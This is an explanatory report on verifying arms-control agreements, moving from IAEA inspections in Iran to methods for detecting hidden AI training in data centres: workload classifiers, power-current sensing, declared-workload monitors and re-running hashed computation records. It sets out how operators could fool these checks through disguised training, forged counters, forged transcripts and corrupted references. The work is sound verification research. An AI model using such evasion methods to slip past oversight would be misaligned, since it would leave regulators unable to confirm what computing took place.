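A second discovery in Iran had a less serious outcome. In January 2023, inspectors found particles enriched to 83.7% at Fordow, an underground plant where Iran had declared enrichment only up to 60%. Iran attributed them to unintended fluctuations as it started 60% production. The explanation was technically plausible because uranium can become more enriched than intended when little gas is leaving a chain of centrifuges. In May 2023, the IAEA said that its information was not inconsistent with Iran's account and that it had no further questions at that stage.

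The 83.7% figure showed the highest enrichment that some of the uranium had reached, but not how much uranium had reached that level. A brief fluctuation or a deliberate experiment could produce a few such particles, while a cylinder full of the material would be much harder to explain. Iran's cooperation helped because the plant's records and further measurements could show whether Iran had accumulated any of this material.

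### The finding of June 2025

Other uranium particles found in Iran led to a finding of non-compliance. In 2018 Israel said that it had taken an archive of nuclear documents from Tehran, and named a warehouse where it said Iran had stored nuclear equipment. Inspectors took samples at the warehouse in 2019 and at other undeclared locations in 2020, and found particles of processed uranium. Iran said that Israel had fabricated the documents, and suggested that sabotage might explain the particles.

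The IAEA did not find these answers credible. In May 2025 it issued a comprehensive assessment of undeclared material and activities at several locations. In its resolution of 12 June, the Board said that Iran had been "sanitizing locations" and had repeatedly failed to give "technically credible explanations" for the particles. Both quotations appear in FDD's *IAEA Refers Iran's Nuclear File to UN Security Council* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank that supports pressure on Iran.

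According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), the Board found in its resolution that Iran's failures to cooperate since 2019 amounted to non-compliance. It separately found that the agency was "not able to verify" that Iran had diverted no nuclear material. The Board did not state that Iran had diverted material or was building a bomb, and neither finding required it to decide what Iran had been doing at the undeclared locations.

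Nineteen members voted for the resolution, 11 abstained, and Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against it. Iran rejected the resolution as political, and Russia and China also objected to the pressure on Iran. On the day of the vote, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the plant the next day, but Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites that morning.

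### What the IAEA has been able to verify since

The agency withdrew its inspectors by the end of June 2025. They returned to many of the undamaged facilities that autumn but not to the bombed ones, as the IAEA (2025) told its Board in November. In late February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and inspections stopped again. When they resumed in June, Iran admitted inspectors only to the Bushehr nuclear power plant.

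The IAEA estimated that Iran had 9,875 kg of enriched uranium when the bombing began, including 440.9 kg enriched up to 60%. It had verified all but 8 kg of the 60% material. In June 2026 the IAEA could not say how much remained or where it was, and it did not know where the new Isfahan plant was. Commercial satellite images had shown regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored some of the 60% uranium, but not what the vehicles were carrying.

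On 9 September 2026, the day it closed the Syrian case, the Board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. Russia, China and Niger voted against. France, Germany, Britain and the United States said the Board had delayed reporting Iran, a mandatory step, for more than a year to give it a chance to cooperate (UK government, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran*, 2026). In a joint statement with Iran, Russia and China said the decision lacked a legal basis and risked politicising a technical matter (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026).

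Little had changed by November. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that Bushehr was the only place inspectors had visited in the previous quarter. *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the agency was "increasingly concerned" about the Isfahan plant and did not know whether it contained nuclear material.

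### When a refusal counts as evidence

Iran argues that the Board has punished it for the effects of an attack. In *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement* (Najafi, 2026), Iran's ambassador says that access to the bombed sites is "materially impossible" and that treaty law excuses a state that cannot perform its obligations. He points out that the IAEA withdrew its own inspectors for safety reasons. He also says that the agency's statute requires "credible and verifiable evidence" of a breach, and that it has never reported the diversion of even a gram.

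Neither of the Board's findings requires proof that material has gone missing, so the argument about diversion does not affect them. The relevant article of the statute refers to non-compliance that the Board "finds to have occurred", but it sets no standard of proof.

Iran's argument about the war is stronger. The IAEA itself calls the situation "unprecedented", and inspectors could hardly work normally at sites under threat of attack. But danger at the bombed sites does not explain why Iran has kept inspectors away from most of the facilities that escaped damage in 2025. Nor does it fully explain the lack of information about the new Isfahan plant, because the agency had offered to examine the plant's design at an office in Tehran. Iran may have had a military reason to refuse, since a government that expects more air strikes will want to keep a plant's location secret.

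A refusal may itself be a breach. It can also be evidence of hidden activity, but only to the extent that an innocent state would be less likely to refuse than one hiding something.

Suppose a government puts the chance of hidden nuclear work at 10%, and expects a state hiding such work to refuse access 90% of the time and an innocent state to refuse 20% of the time. A refusal then raises the probability of hidden work to 33%. If an innocent state under attack would refuse 70% of the time, a refusal raises it to only about 13%. By this reasoning, Iran's failure to explain the particles before June 2025 was stronger evidence of concealment than its later refusal to open bombed sites. That refusal still leaves the agency unable to account for the uranium, which is dangerous whatever Iran's motive.

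The North Korean case was clearer in this respect because measurements had already contradicted North Korea's declaration when it refused a visit to two specific places that could have helped resolve the discrepancy. An innocent state would have had much to gain from such a limited visit, even if it had military secrets to protect.

### Majorities and abstentions

The IAEA's Board decides these questions by a simple majority of votes cast, so abstentions do not count. The test ban treaty would require 30 of 51 council members, or 59%, to approve an inspection. A similar rule would require 21 votes on the IAEA's 35-member Board.

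The finding against North Korea and the 2026 referral of Iran would have passed under that rule. The 2011 finding against Syria, with 17 votes, and the 2025 finding against Iran, with 19, would have failed. Yet later evidence has supported the Syrian finding most clearly. Governments may abstain because they doubt the evidence or want to avoid offending someone, and a vote count does not distinguish between these reasons.

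### Evidence from intelligence services

Foreign intelligence contributed to all three cases. Inspectors who examine only what a state declares are unlikely to find what it has hidden, and the IAEA's routine inspections had missed a large secret weapons programme in Iraq before 1991. The Board affirmed soon afterwards that the agency could use information from member states.

A state accused on the basis of foreign intelligence has good grounds to object. It usually cannot question the source, examine the original material or learn what the intelligence service left out. The service may belong to an enemy that chooses which countries to expose and which to ignore. Israel, which says it took the Iranian archive, has not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and has bombed nuclear sites in Syria and Iran. In the Corfu Channel case, by contrast, experts from both sides watched the test that helped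 the court decide what Albania must have known.

Intelligence can also be false. In March 2003 the IAEA told the Security Council that documents supposedly showing an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were forgeries. The agency could expose them because it had copies and could check the names, dates and letterheads. A summary alone would have been much harder to test.

The best safeguard against faulty intelligence is to use it to decide where to look, then collect evidence that does not depend on whoever supplied it. If a foreign service names a warehouse and inspectors then find processed uranium there, the find strongly supports the service's claim, because few ordinary warehouses contain any. The accused state can still dispute the laboratory work or offer another explanation for the particles, as Iran did successfully when it attributed particles to contaminated centrifuge parts.

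Clean cloths and anonymous labels would not reveal whether an intelligence service had planted particles at a site before naming it. But a state that suspected this would have a strong reason to preserve the site, so that inspectors could look for drains, waste and equipment consistent with real nuclear work. If the state removes soil or demolishes buildings, it destroys evidence that might have cleared it.

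If the state refuses access, nobody can make this kind of check, and the Board has to judge the intelligence without it, as it did with the satellite images of North Korea. Its members could at least see those images, which gave them more to assess than an assurance from Washington. Today the IAEA and governments that distrust American intelligence can buy similar images from commercial companies.

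## Classifiers that tell training from other computing

Inspectors can treat a particle of highly enriched uranium as suspicious because few legitimate activities produce one. Data centres have no comparable marker of training, because the same chip can train a model and later answer customers' questions, and both jobs consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers.

In 2026 two research teams built classifiers that used signals such as power draw to distinguish training from other workloads, with 97% to 98% accuracy in tests. If an agreement covered 100,000 chips, however, a classifier with that accuracy could wrongly flag thousands of them every day.

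### Why training leaves a trace

Running a finished model is called *inference*. The chip makes a *forward pass*, sending text through the model's layers to produce an output. Training also starts with a forward pass, then adds two phases. In the *backward pass*, the chip works back through the layers to calculate how much each of the model's weights (its internal numbers) contributed to its errors. The chip then adjusts the weights in an *update*.

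The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. Training on a given text therefore takes about three times as much computation as running the model on it, and correspondingly more energy. A verifier who measures only energy cannot use this ratio directly to identify training, because running inference on three times as much text takes about the same amount of computation as training.

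The pattern over time is more useful. During a weight update, the chip mostly moves data in and out of memory, so it briefly draws less current. Training also fills memory differently, because the chip has to keep intermediate results from the forward pass until the backward pass has used them. When many chips train one model together, they regularly pause their calculations to exchange results. According to *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), these pauses make a large data centre's total power use rise and fall about once a second.

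Some inference looks much like training. A chatbot reads the user's whole prompt before it generates an answer. This phase, called *prefill*, resembles the forward pass of training because the chip processes a lot of text at once. In Rahman and Tajdari (2026), *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, 101 of 286 inference set-ups (35%) on one type of chip had a ratio of calculation to memory traffic within the range for training. A simple rule based on that ratio would have flagged those 101 as training.

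### Reading the chip's own counters

Rahman and Tajdari used nine counters that NVIDIA chips provide for routine monitoring. These measure power draw, temperature, memory use, clock speeds, how busy the chip is and how much data it exchanges with the rest of the computer. Reading them once a second does not noticeably slow the chip or reveal what it is computing.

The two researchers made 1,404 runs on nine chip models, from a laptop chip to NVIDIA's B200 data-centre chip. Training accounted for 867 runs, nearly half of them disguised. Another 352 were inference, and 185 were other jobs such as physics simulations, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. The researchers cut the readings into 30-second windows and calculated 166 statistics for each, including averages, variability and repeating rhythms. A *random forest*, a program that combines the votes of several hundred decision trees,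 used these statistics to classify the chip's activity as training or not.

On runs held back for testing, the classifier was right 98.2% of the time. It flagged 98.9% of training (its *recall*, or detection probability) and 3.06% of other computing. These rates appear to be per 30-second window. If so, a monitor that acted on every window would each day make 2,880 decisions per chip and raise about 88 false flags on each chip that did no training.

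The classifier also worked on unfamiliar hardware. When the researchers fitted it to data from eight of the chip models and tested it on the ninth, accuracy was above 99% every time. But the ninth chip was largely running programs that were also in the data from the other eight. In a harder test, which left a whole program out of the fitting data, average accuracy on ordinary workloads was 97.6%.

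Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge several gaps. They used no more than eight chips at once, all from NVIDIA. An agreement that included China would also have to cover chips from Huawei and others. None of their inference runs served many users at the same time, although this is a large part of what commercial data centres do.

All these results depend on the operator being unable to forge the counters. Software under the operator's control normally reads them, so Rahman and Tajdari assume that new hardware would protect the readings, sign them before transmission and confirm that nobody had replaced the monitoring program. This protection is not yet in place. In *adversarially robust workload classification using hardware sensors*, a proposal on the charitable funding site Manifund, Rahman acknowledges that weaknesses in NVIDIA's software and in operating systems could let someone falsify the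 readings, and proposes using hardware sensors instead.

### Measuring the current from outside

An external sensor avoids the forgery problem if inspectors own it and can stop the operator from tampering with it. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single NVIDIA H200, a data-centre chip, and sampled the current about 10 million times a second.

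The ordinary data consisted of 930 five-second recordings, ten for each condition. The conditions were inference and three kinds of training for each of 17 families of openly available language models, plus 25 others, such as sorting numbers and sitting idle. A random forest classified the recordings as training, inference or other work, and was right 97% of the time on model families it had not seen before. Labeling every recording as training would have been right 55% of the time, because 510 of the 930 were training.

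A slower instrument might be enough for inspections. Nearly all the useful information was at frequencies below 20 kilohertz, and cutting the sampling rate by a factor of 256 reduced accuracy only from about 97% to 95%. Inspectors would still need access to each monitored chip, and probably a continuing presence on site.

For inference, Gargiulo and Kulp recorded only prefill forward passes, with no decode, so their 97% accuracy figure does not establish how often ordinary text generation would cause a false alarm.

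### Results against disguised training

Both teams also tested training that they had disguised as permitted work. When Rahman and Tajdari included examples of a disguise in the classifier's training data, the classifier detected all further cases of that disguise. Results for unfamiliar disguises matter more, because a real violator could use one that the verifiers had never seen. Across 20 families of unfamiliar disguises, accuracy averaged 92.2%. It was 87% and 43% for the two families designed with knowledge of the classifier's internal workings.

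Gargiulo and Kulp tested four disguises, leaving each out of the classifier's training data in turn. The classifier detected three of the disguises at least 99% of the time and the fourth 48% to 88% of the time. An extra detection rule raised the detection rate for the fourth to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69% on the models for which the researchers measured the slowdown.

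A classifier's failure to flag a chip is less reassuring when its detection rate is low. Suppose a government thinks there is a 10% chance that a chip is secretly being used for training, and the classifier does not flag it. If the classifier detects 98.9% of such training, the probability falls to about 0.1%. If the training is disguised and the classifier detects only 43% of it, the probability falls to about 6%. Both figures assume a false-alarm rate of 3.06%.

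### How often a flag would be right

Neither study estimates how often a flag would be correct under a real agreement, but Rahman and Tajdari's error rates allow a rough calculation. Dividing the 98.9% detection probability by the 3.06% false-alarm rate gives a likelihood ratio of about 32. If one case in 1,000 is a violation, a flag raises the odds of a violation from 1:999 to about 32:999, so about 3% of flags would be correct.

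The table repeats this calculation for other base rates. Its last column uses the 43% detection rate for the hardest disguise, again assuming the false-alarm rate does not change.

| Share of cases that are violations | Flags that are right, ordinary training | Flags that are right, hardest disguise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 78% | 61% |
| 1 in 100 | 25% | 12% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3% | 1.4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.3% | 0.1% |

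In Rahman and Tajdari's own tests, 97.4% of the flags were correct. That figure is much higher because 62% of their runs were training, a share that would be unlikely in a country complying with an agreement to limit training.

The classifier's probability scores need the same correction. Rahman and Tajdari weighted the data so that training and non-training counted equally, so a score of 90% is accurate only if half of all cases are training. Where one case in 1,000 is a violation, the same score would correspond to a probability of about 0.9%.

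Monitoring many chips would also produce more false flags than inspectors could investigate. If the classifier assessed each of 100,000 compliant chips once a day, it would raise about 3,060 false flags daily, and inspectors would soon learn to ignore them.

Computer security specialists have faced this difficulty for decades. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that the false-alarm rate limits the usefulness of an intrusion detector more than the detection probability does. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, found that specialists still did not clearly understand how low the false-alarm rate had to be.

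Even a correct flag would not establish a breach. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests that an agreement should permit some training, such as small runs or models for narrow, safe purposes. A classifier that recognises training would flag permitted training too, so inspectors would still have to find out how large a run was and what it was for.

### When repeated readings repeat the same mistake

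One remedy is to wait for several flags before acting. If each reading independently had a 3.06% chance of being wrong, three false flags in a row would occur about three times in 100,000. Three flags would then raise the probability of a violation from 0.1% to 97%.

But a chip often runs the same program for hours, and a classifier that misreads the program once may misread it every time. Suppose the classifier always misreads 2% of legitimate programs and misreads the rest about 1% of the time. The overall false-alarm rate is still about 3.06%, but three flags in a row now raise the probability only to about 5%. Waiting for more flags would hardly help, because nearly all the remaining false alarms would come from programs the classifier always misreads.

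Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, found an extreme case of this after rebuilding Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier from their published data and applying it to new recordings from an H200. The version that had learned from disguised training flagged all 170 prefill windows, which came from a single run, and none of the decode windows. The combined false-alarm rate was 16.7% only because there were five times as many decode windows as prefill windows. A data centre doing only prefill would have been flagged constantly.

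The version fitted only to ordinary recordings flagged just 2.4% of the prefill windows, but it completely missed one of the disguised training runs, which the other version caught. The other version was therefore better at detecting disguises but raised more false alarms on prefill, a legitimate workload that the tuning data did not represent well. The experiment does not measure how Gargiulo and Kulp's original classifier would perform, because Kimpson's equipment handled the signal differently and the rebuilt version reached 91% accuracy on the original recordings, compared with the published 97%.

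Checking more chips has the same limitation as checking one chip more often. If a company runs one service on 10,000 chips and the classifier misclassifies that service as training, it could flag all 10,000 at once. Inspectors might take those flags as strong evidence of a large training run.

Kimpson and colleagues developed a formal way to combine repeated readings of a data centre's total power use. They compared each five-minute reading with 5,000 simulated readings from facilities that were running inference as their main job. The share of these that looked at least as suspicious is called p. They then calculated:

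evidence from one reading = 1 ÷ (2 × √p)

The verifier multiplies the results and raises an alarm when the product exceeds 1,000. An average reading, with a p of 0.5, multiplies the product by 0.7, while one with a p of 0.01 multiplies it by 5. If the readings' errors are independent, an innocent facility has at most a one in 1,000 chance of triggering an alarm, however long the verifier watches.

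In simulations of the most effective disguise, single readings detected training only 27% of the time, but the combined test caught 87% of runs within a day. It raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days of permitted work, close to the intended rate.

The guarantee fails if an innocent facility is persistently unusual. If its work is so regular that every reading has a p of 0.01, the product passes 1,000 after five readings, or 25 minutes. Raising the alarm threshold to a million would delay the false alarm by only 20 minutes, to the ninth reading. Kimpson and colleagues name legitimate jobs that might have a training-like rhythm, including bulk evaluations of a model and prefill on dedicated groups of chips. They recommend calibrating the test on each facility's own permitted work.

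### What a test set can certify

A false accusation against a state would be far more serious than a false flag on a chip. Suppose an agreement covers 1,000 sites, inspectors judge each one daily, and the parties will tolerate an average of one false accusation in ten years. Inspectors would make 3.65 million decisions in that time, so no more than about 3 in 10 million of them could be false accusations. Even at that rate, there would be a 63% chance of at least one false accusation during the decade.

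Testing can show that a classifier's error rate is very low only if it uses a very large number of cases whose correct classification is known. If the true error rate is r, the chance of no errors in n independent trials is (1 − r)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when r is about 3 ÷ n. After n trials without an error, testers can therefore be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3 ÷ n.

| Independent trials without an error | 95% upper bound on the false-alarm rate | False flags a day at that rate, 100,000 chips |
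|---|---|---|
| 56 | 5% | About 5,000 |
| 537 | 0.6% | About 560 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 30 |
| 11 million | 3 in 10 million | About one a month |

Rahman and Tajdari had 537 runs that were not training. Even if the classifier had made no mistakes on them, the result could not have established a false-positive rate below about 0.6%, roughly 20,000 times too high for the accusation standard above. Many of these runs repeated the same programs on different chips. There were fewer than 60 distinct non-training programs, so the data are much weaker evidence of how the classifier would treat a new one. If the classifier were either right on every run of a program or wrong on every run, the bound would be about 5%.

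Cutting the recordings into shorter pieces would not help. The study produced 26,496 windows, but 50 windows from the same simulation are not 50 independent tests of whether the classifier can recognise simulations.

Certifying an error rate of 3 in 10 million would take about 11 million independent trials without an error. At one decision a day each, the 1,000 sites would need 30 years to produce that many, even if every day at every site counted as independent. Governments and companies could collect cases faster by pooling recordings in a shared test archive, but they could hardly assemble 11 million truly different workloads.

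Verifiers could use a much less accurate classifier if a flag only led to another check, such as re-running recorded computations. If the classifier wrongly flagged 1% of daily site judgements, inspectors would have about ten sites a day to follow up. To meet the same accusation standard, the second check would have to confirm no more than about one false flag in 36,500. Certifying that would still take about 110,000 error-free trials. These would have to use cases that the classifier had wrongly flagged, because the second check might fail on the same workloads.

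### Tuning a rule on its own test data

Gargiulo and Kulp's extra detection rule shows how easily a test can understate false alarms. When their classifier labelled a recording as inference, the rule changed the label to training if the recording contained a brief, deep dip in current with the frequency pattern of a weight update.

Gargiulo and Kulp set the threshold for the depth of the dip to the lowest value at which the rule relabeled none of their ordinary inference or non-AI recordings. This choice guaranteed that the rule added no false alarms on those recordings, so the result isn't evidence of how it would perform on others. A new program might produce a slightly deeper dip than any in the collection.

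They then set the threshold using part of the data and counted false alarms on the rest. The rule added 0.6, 2.5 and 1.4 percentage points to the false-alarm rates of three versions of the classifier. If 100,000 compliant chips were each judged once a day, an extra 2.5 points would add 2,500 false flags daily.

Those 2.5 points correspond to about ten of the 420 recordings of workloads other than training. Since Gargiulo and Kulp recorded each workload ten times, a single workload that the rule consistently misclassified could account for the whole increase. Their held-out test for that version kept all recordings of a workload on the same side of the split. A random split would probably have put recordings of the same workload on both sides, and the test might not have revealed the problem.

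An agreement would need the same separation between the people who tune a classifier and the people who measure its error rate. A developer's government that supplied all the examples of legitimate work could argue for a threshold that let too much through, while a rival government that chose the examples could leave out workloads that cause false alarms. Independent testers would need programs that neither side had used for tuning.

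### Comparing a chip with its declared work

In the follow-up study, Kimpson also tested a method that does not need to recognise training. The operator declares what a chip will do, inspectors record it doing that work, and software flags anything that looks different from the recordings. The test used one chip running a small language model, and the declared work was prefill, decode and idling.

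The software was developed without any examples of training, but it flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including disguised training. It also flagged 0.6% of decode windows and 0.1% of idle ones. Kimpson then set the monitor to raise an alarm only after three flags among five consecutive windows. The monitor detected all 188 episodes of hidden training in the main test, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

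Almost all of those hours were idle time. The monitor was tested on only about 28 minutes of decode and raised no alarms, so the same 3 ÷ n reasoning gives an upper bound of 6.3 false alarms an hour, or about 150 a day on each busy chip.

The reference recordings also have to cover normal variation. When Kimpson used about four minutes from a single decode run as the reference, the software flagged 29% of the decode recorded on other days, although the program had not changed. Inspectors would need to record each workload on several days.

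An incomplete reference can cause false alarms or missed training. When Kimpson left out prefill, the software flagged all of it. An operator would complain about this immediately, and inspectors could add the missing recordings. Training was missed when Kimpson fitted the software to decode alone but used both decode and idling to set the alarm threshold. Idling scored as so unfamiliar that the threshold rose above the scores for training. The monitor then missed all 188 episodes and raised no false alarms, so its log showed no sign of the failure.

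Inspectors could catch this failure by running known training on the chip. The working monitor flagged 100% of such training, while the broken one flagged 0.17%. An operator could also corrupt the reference deliberately, so inspectors would have to control how it was recorded. They would need difficult test cases as well as obvious ones, because a partly corrupted monitor can still detect undisguised training.

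An alarm from this system means only that the chip did something unlike its declared work. In Kimpson's test, undeclared work unrelated to AI kept the monitor in alarm 99.8% of the time. If an agreement required operators to declare every workload, running an undeclared one could itself be a breach, and that would be easier to prove than prohibited training. Kimpson compares such an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which prompts an inquiry and may have an innocent explanation. A commercial data centre that served many models and changed them often would have far more workloads to declare than Kimpson's single chip, and inspectors would have to record each new one before they could tell it from a violation.

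## Checking records of what the chips computed

When Kimpson's monitor raises an alarm, inspectors know that a chip departed from its declared work, but not what it did instead. Several researchers have proposed a more direct check, in which the operator keeps records of its computations and a verifier re-runs a random sample of them. Matching results are good evidence that the chips did what the operator said, but a mismatch doesn't prove cheating, because computers can get slightly different results from the same program even when the operator is honest.

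### Shavit's proposal

The operator has to commit to its records before it learns which ones the verifier will examine. It can do this with a *hash*, a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. Any change to the file changes the hash, and nobody can feasibly recover the file from its hash or construct a different file with the same hash. This lets the operator hand over a hash without revealing the file, and prevents it from substituting a different file later.

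*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) applied this idea to agreements on AI training. Software built into each AI chip would briefly freeze the chip at random moments and hash the part of the model's weights in its memory. The operator would store the weights themselves. The timing has to be random because an operator who knew the schedule could swap in harmless weights just before each snapshot.

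Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips, read the hashes and look for tampering. For each hash, the operator would have to produce a *training transcript*, containing the training data in order, the settings and a series of checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training). Repeating all of the training would take as much computation as the original run, so the verifier would instead choose a few pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, repeat the training between them and see whether the result came close to the second checkpoint. These checks would run on a small, isolated cluster that both sides trusted, so that the verifier never saw the data.

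Large runs use so many chips that a few inspections can find them. By Shavit's figures, a run of 1.27 × 10²⁶ operations would occupy about 4,000 of NVIDIA's H100 chips for a year. If the operator owned 100,000, a randomly chosen chip would have a 4% chance of having taken part. If chips logged a snapshot every ten days on average, a participating chip would have a 95% chance of logging at least one in a month. About 60 inspections a year would then have a 90% chance of finding a snapshot from the run. The same chance of catching a run the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, would take about 24,000 inspections, because ten chips could complete it in a year.

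Shavit acknowledged several gaps. Chips already sold may lack the necessary security features. The logging software could not reliably distinguish training from work such as climate modelling, so some chips would have to be exempt. Researchers had found ways to forge transcripts that passed spot checks. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe one possible trick, in which the "training" program overwrites the weights with values that the operator calculated earlier and hid in the data. They suggest countermeasures, such as forcing the operator to start from verifiably random weights, but accept that someone may invent an attack that defeats them.

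### Cankaya's design

More recent proposals do not rely on features inside the chips. In *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, Cankaya reports on a workshop where about 40 people mostly agreed on a basic approach. Operators would declare their workloads, and verifiers would check them using devices added to existing data centres and a separate cluster with tightly limited outputs.

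Cankaya, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, developed a detailed version in 2026. Optical splitters send a copy of the traffic entering and leaving a group of AI servers to simple devices called *network taps*. The taps hash the traffic, sign the hashes and send only these to the verifier. The operator keeps the readable data (plaintext). Later the verifier selects some hashes, and the operator loads the matching plaintext into a secure evaluation environment on its own premises. Computers there check that the data match the hashes, re-run the computation and report little more than whether the checks passed.

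Each side does the check on its own equipment and they compare the answers, so neither has to trust the other's chips. The operator also receives a copy of everything the verifier's equipment sends out and can check it for leaks. The only parts that both sides must trust are optical components with no programmable logic, which they can take apart and inspect.

The design is less developed for training than for inference. Chips that train a model together exchange far more data than taps on a data centre's outside connections would capture, so the verifier would have to either put the whole training cluster inside one monitored perimeter or sample the very fast links between the chips. Cankaya suggests starting with inference and auditing finished models until methods for checking training are ready.

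Checking inference would still help enforce a limit on training, because a chip that spent the day answering queries could not have spent it training a model. But the verifier would need to account for nearly all of the data centre's capacity. Baker and colleagues warn that an operator could hide spare capacity by exaggerating its declared work, for instance by claiming to have run the same job several times.

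### How many records to check

Suppose a fraction f of the records is false and the verifier checks n of them at random. The chance of finding at least one false record is:

detection probability = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 0.1% of records are false, 3,000 checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one. The total number of records barely affects this result, as long as it is much larger than the sample.

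| Random checks | 1% of records false | 0.1% false | 0.01% false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 95% | 26% | 3% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 95% | 26% |
| 30,000 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 95% |

For inference, checking a few thousand records takes little computation. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) estimates that re-running 3,200 typical exchanges with a large model would take about a hundred-thousandth of the computation behind one day's traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes queries to many AI models. A few dozen ordinary server processors could probably re-run them in a day, without any AI chips.

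However, 0.1% of a year's output from a data centre with 100,000 chips is 36,500 chip-days. By Shavit's figures, training PaLM, a large Google model from 2022, would take about 29,600 chip-days on H100s. One audit of 3,000 records a year might therefore miss a run of that size 5% of the time. If the verifier checked 3,000 records every day and the operator falsified 0.1% of each day's records, the chance of missing all of them would fall to about 0.25% after two days.

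The formula applies only to records that exist. A secret data centre produces none, so the verifier also needs a reliable inventory of chips, which Cankaya treats as a separate problem. The taps must capture all the traffic and hash it correctly. An operator that could send data by a hidden radio link or through the power cables could run undeclared work without the taps detecting it. The operator must also be unable to predict or influence which records are checked, as with the cans of plutonium that IAEA inspectors select.

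The formula also assumes that re-running a computation exposes every false record and never rejects a true one. If each check had a 1% false-alarm rate, a verifier checking 3,000 records, three of them false, would flag those three and about 30 true ones, so only about 9% of the flags would be right.

### Why honest results differ

Most differences come from rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so adding them in a different order can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds the answer back to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first and then adds the 8 to 1,000, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. An AI chip adds many numbers in parallel, in an order that depends on the chip's design, the software version and the *batch size*, which is how many requests the chip processes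 together.

Cankaya ran openly available language models with standard inference software. Repeated runs usually gave identical results, down to the last bit, when the type of chip, software, number format, batch size and division of work among chips stayed the same. Different physical chips of the same type also gave identical results. The exceptions came from a few programs that let parallel calculations add their results in whatever order they finished. But a major update to NVIDIA's software libraries changed a model's internal values by 1% to 5%.

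If the operator records these conditions, the verifier can demand an exact match. The verifier does not need the same chips. Cankaya wrote a program that imitates the rounding of four types of NVIDIA chip on an ordinary processor. In a test on one part of a small language model, it reproduced all 71 million intermediate values exactly. *EigenAI* (2026) also reduces verification to a comparison of two outputs, but requires operators to fix the driver and software versions and turn off any functions that give variable results.

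Results vary much more when the conditions differ. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) compared three types of NVIDIA chip. The text differed between at least two of them on 31% to 100% of problems, depending on the model and test. A correction eliminated these differences in some cases. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) cites earlier work in which changing the batch size or the number of chips altered a model's accuracy on a mathematics test by up to 9%.

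Software that gives the same result at any batch size is becoming more common. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that two popular inference programs, vLLM and SGLang, have adopted this approach. Such software makes re-running easier but can remove useful evidence. If an operator secretly added requests to a batch, ordinary software would often round the declared requests' results differently, and the verifier might notice. The newer software would leave those results unchanged. Cankaya suggests that an agreement could require software whose rounding depends on whatever the verifier wants to check. However, batch size made no difference in some of Cankaya's tests, especially with prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens (words or parts of words).

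### Allowing for small differences in inference

When an exact match is impractical, the verifier can accept results that are close enough. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to do this for language models, which choose each token partly at random. If the operator discloses the starting value of its random-number generator, the verifier can recompute each choice and, where the operator's token differs, measure how close that token came to being chosen. More than 98% of tokens matched exactly. The verifier averages the remaining differences over many tokens and compares the average with a threshold set from honest runs.

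Karvonen and colleagues measured detection at a false-alarm rate of 1%. After 300 tokens, the test almost perfectly distinguished the full model from a version the operator had compressed to save computing. Detecting subtler changes took thousands of tokens. When they set the threshold using a mixture of chip types, the basic test could no longer reliably detect two of the smallest changes in one model. Comparing only matching equipment solved the problem, as did giving more weight to rare, large differences.

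They also had to decide which runs counted as honest. One legitimate inference program differed from the others about as much as a shortcut the test was meant to catch, so they left it out of the main honest group. An operator using that program could have faced repeated false alarms, but including the program would have made the shortcut harder to detect. Governments would face the same choice and would have to list the permitted equipment and software before anyone could measure a false-alarm rate.

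### Re-running training

Experts disagree about whether training can be exactly reproducible. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) calls it "inherently non-reproducible" and argues that a mismatched hash therefore "proves nothing". *DASH* (2026) describes training with identical results as increasingly standard in industry. Much of the disagreement is about speed. Common training software adds some results in an unpredictable order because this is faster, but developers can impose a fixed order. *DASH* reports that doing so in one important part of a model can reduce training speed by up to 37.9%. The paper's improved scheduling recovers some of that speed by making the affected step up to 1.28 times faster.

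Critics of Cankaya's design expect the practical burden to be larger. Every component of the training system has to be reproducible, including closed software from chip makers, and any update could break that reproducibility. Honest operators would face the same burden as cheats, and both would have a reason to move work to unmonitored chips. Cankaya replies that developers already have an incentive to use reproducible training, because it is more stable. Companies may use it for their largest runs for that reason, but they are less likely to use it for every experiment.

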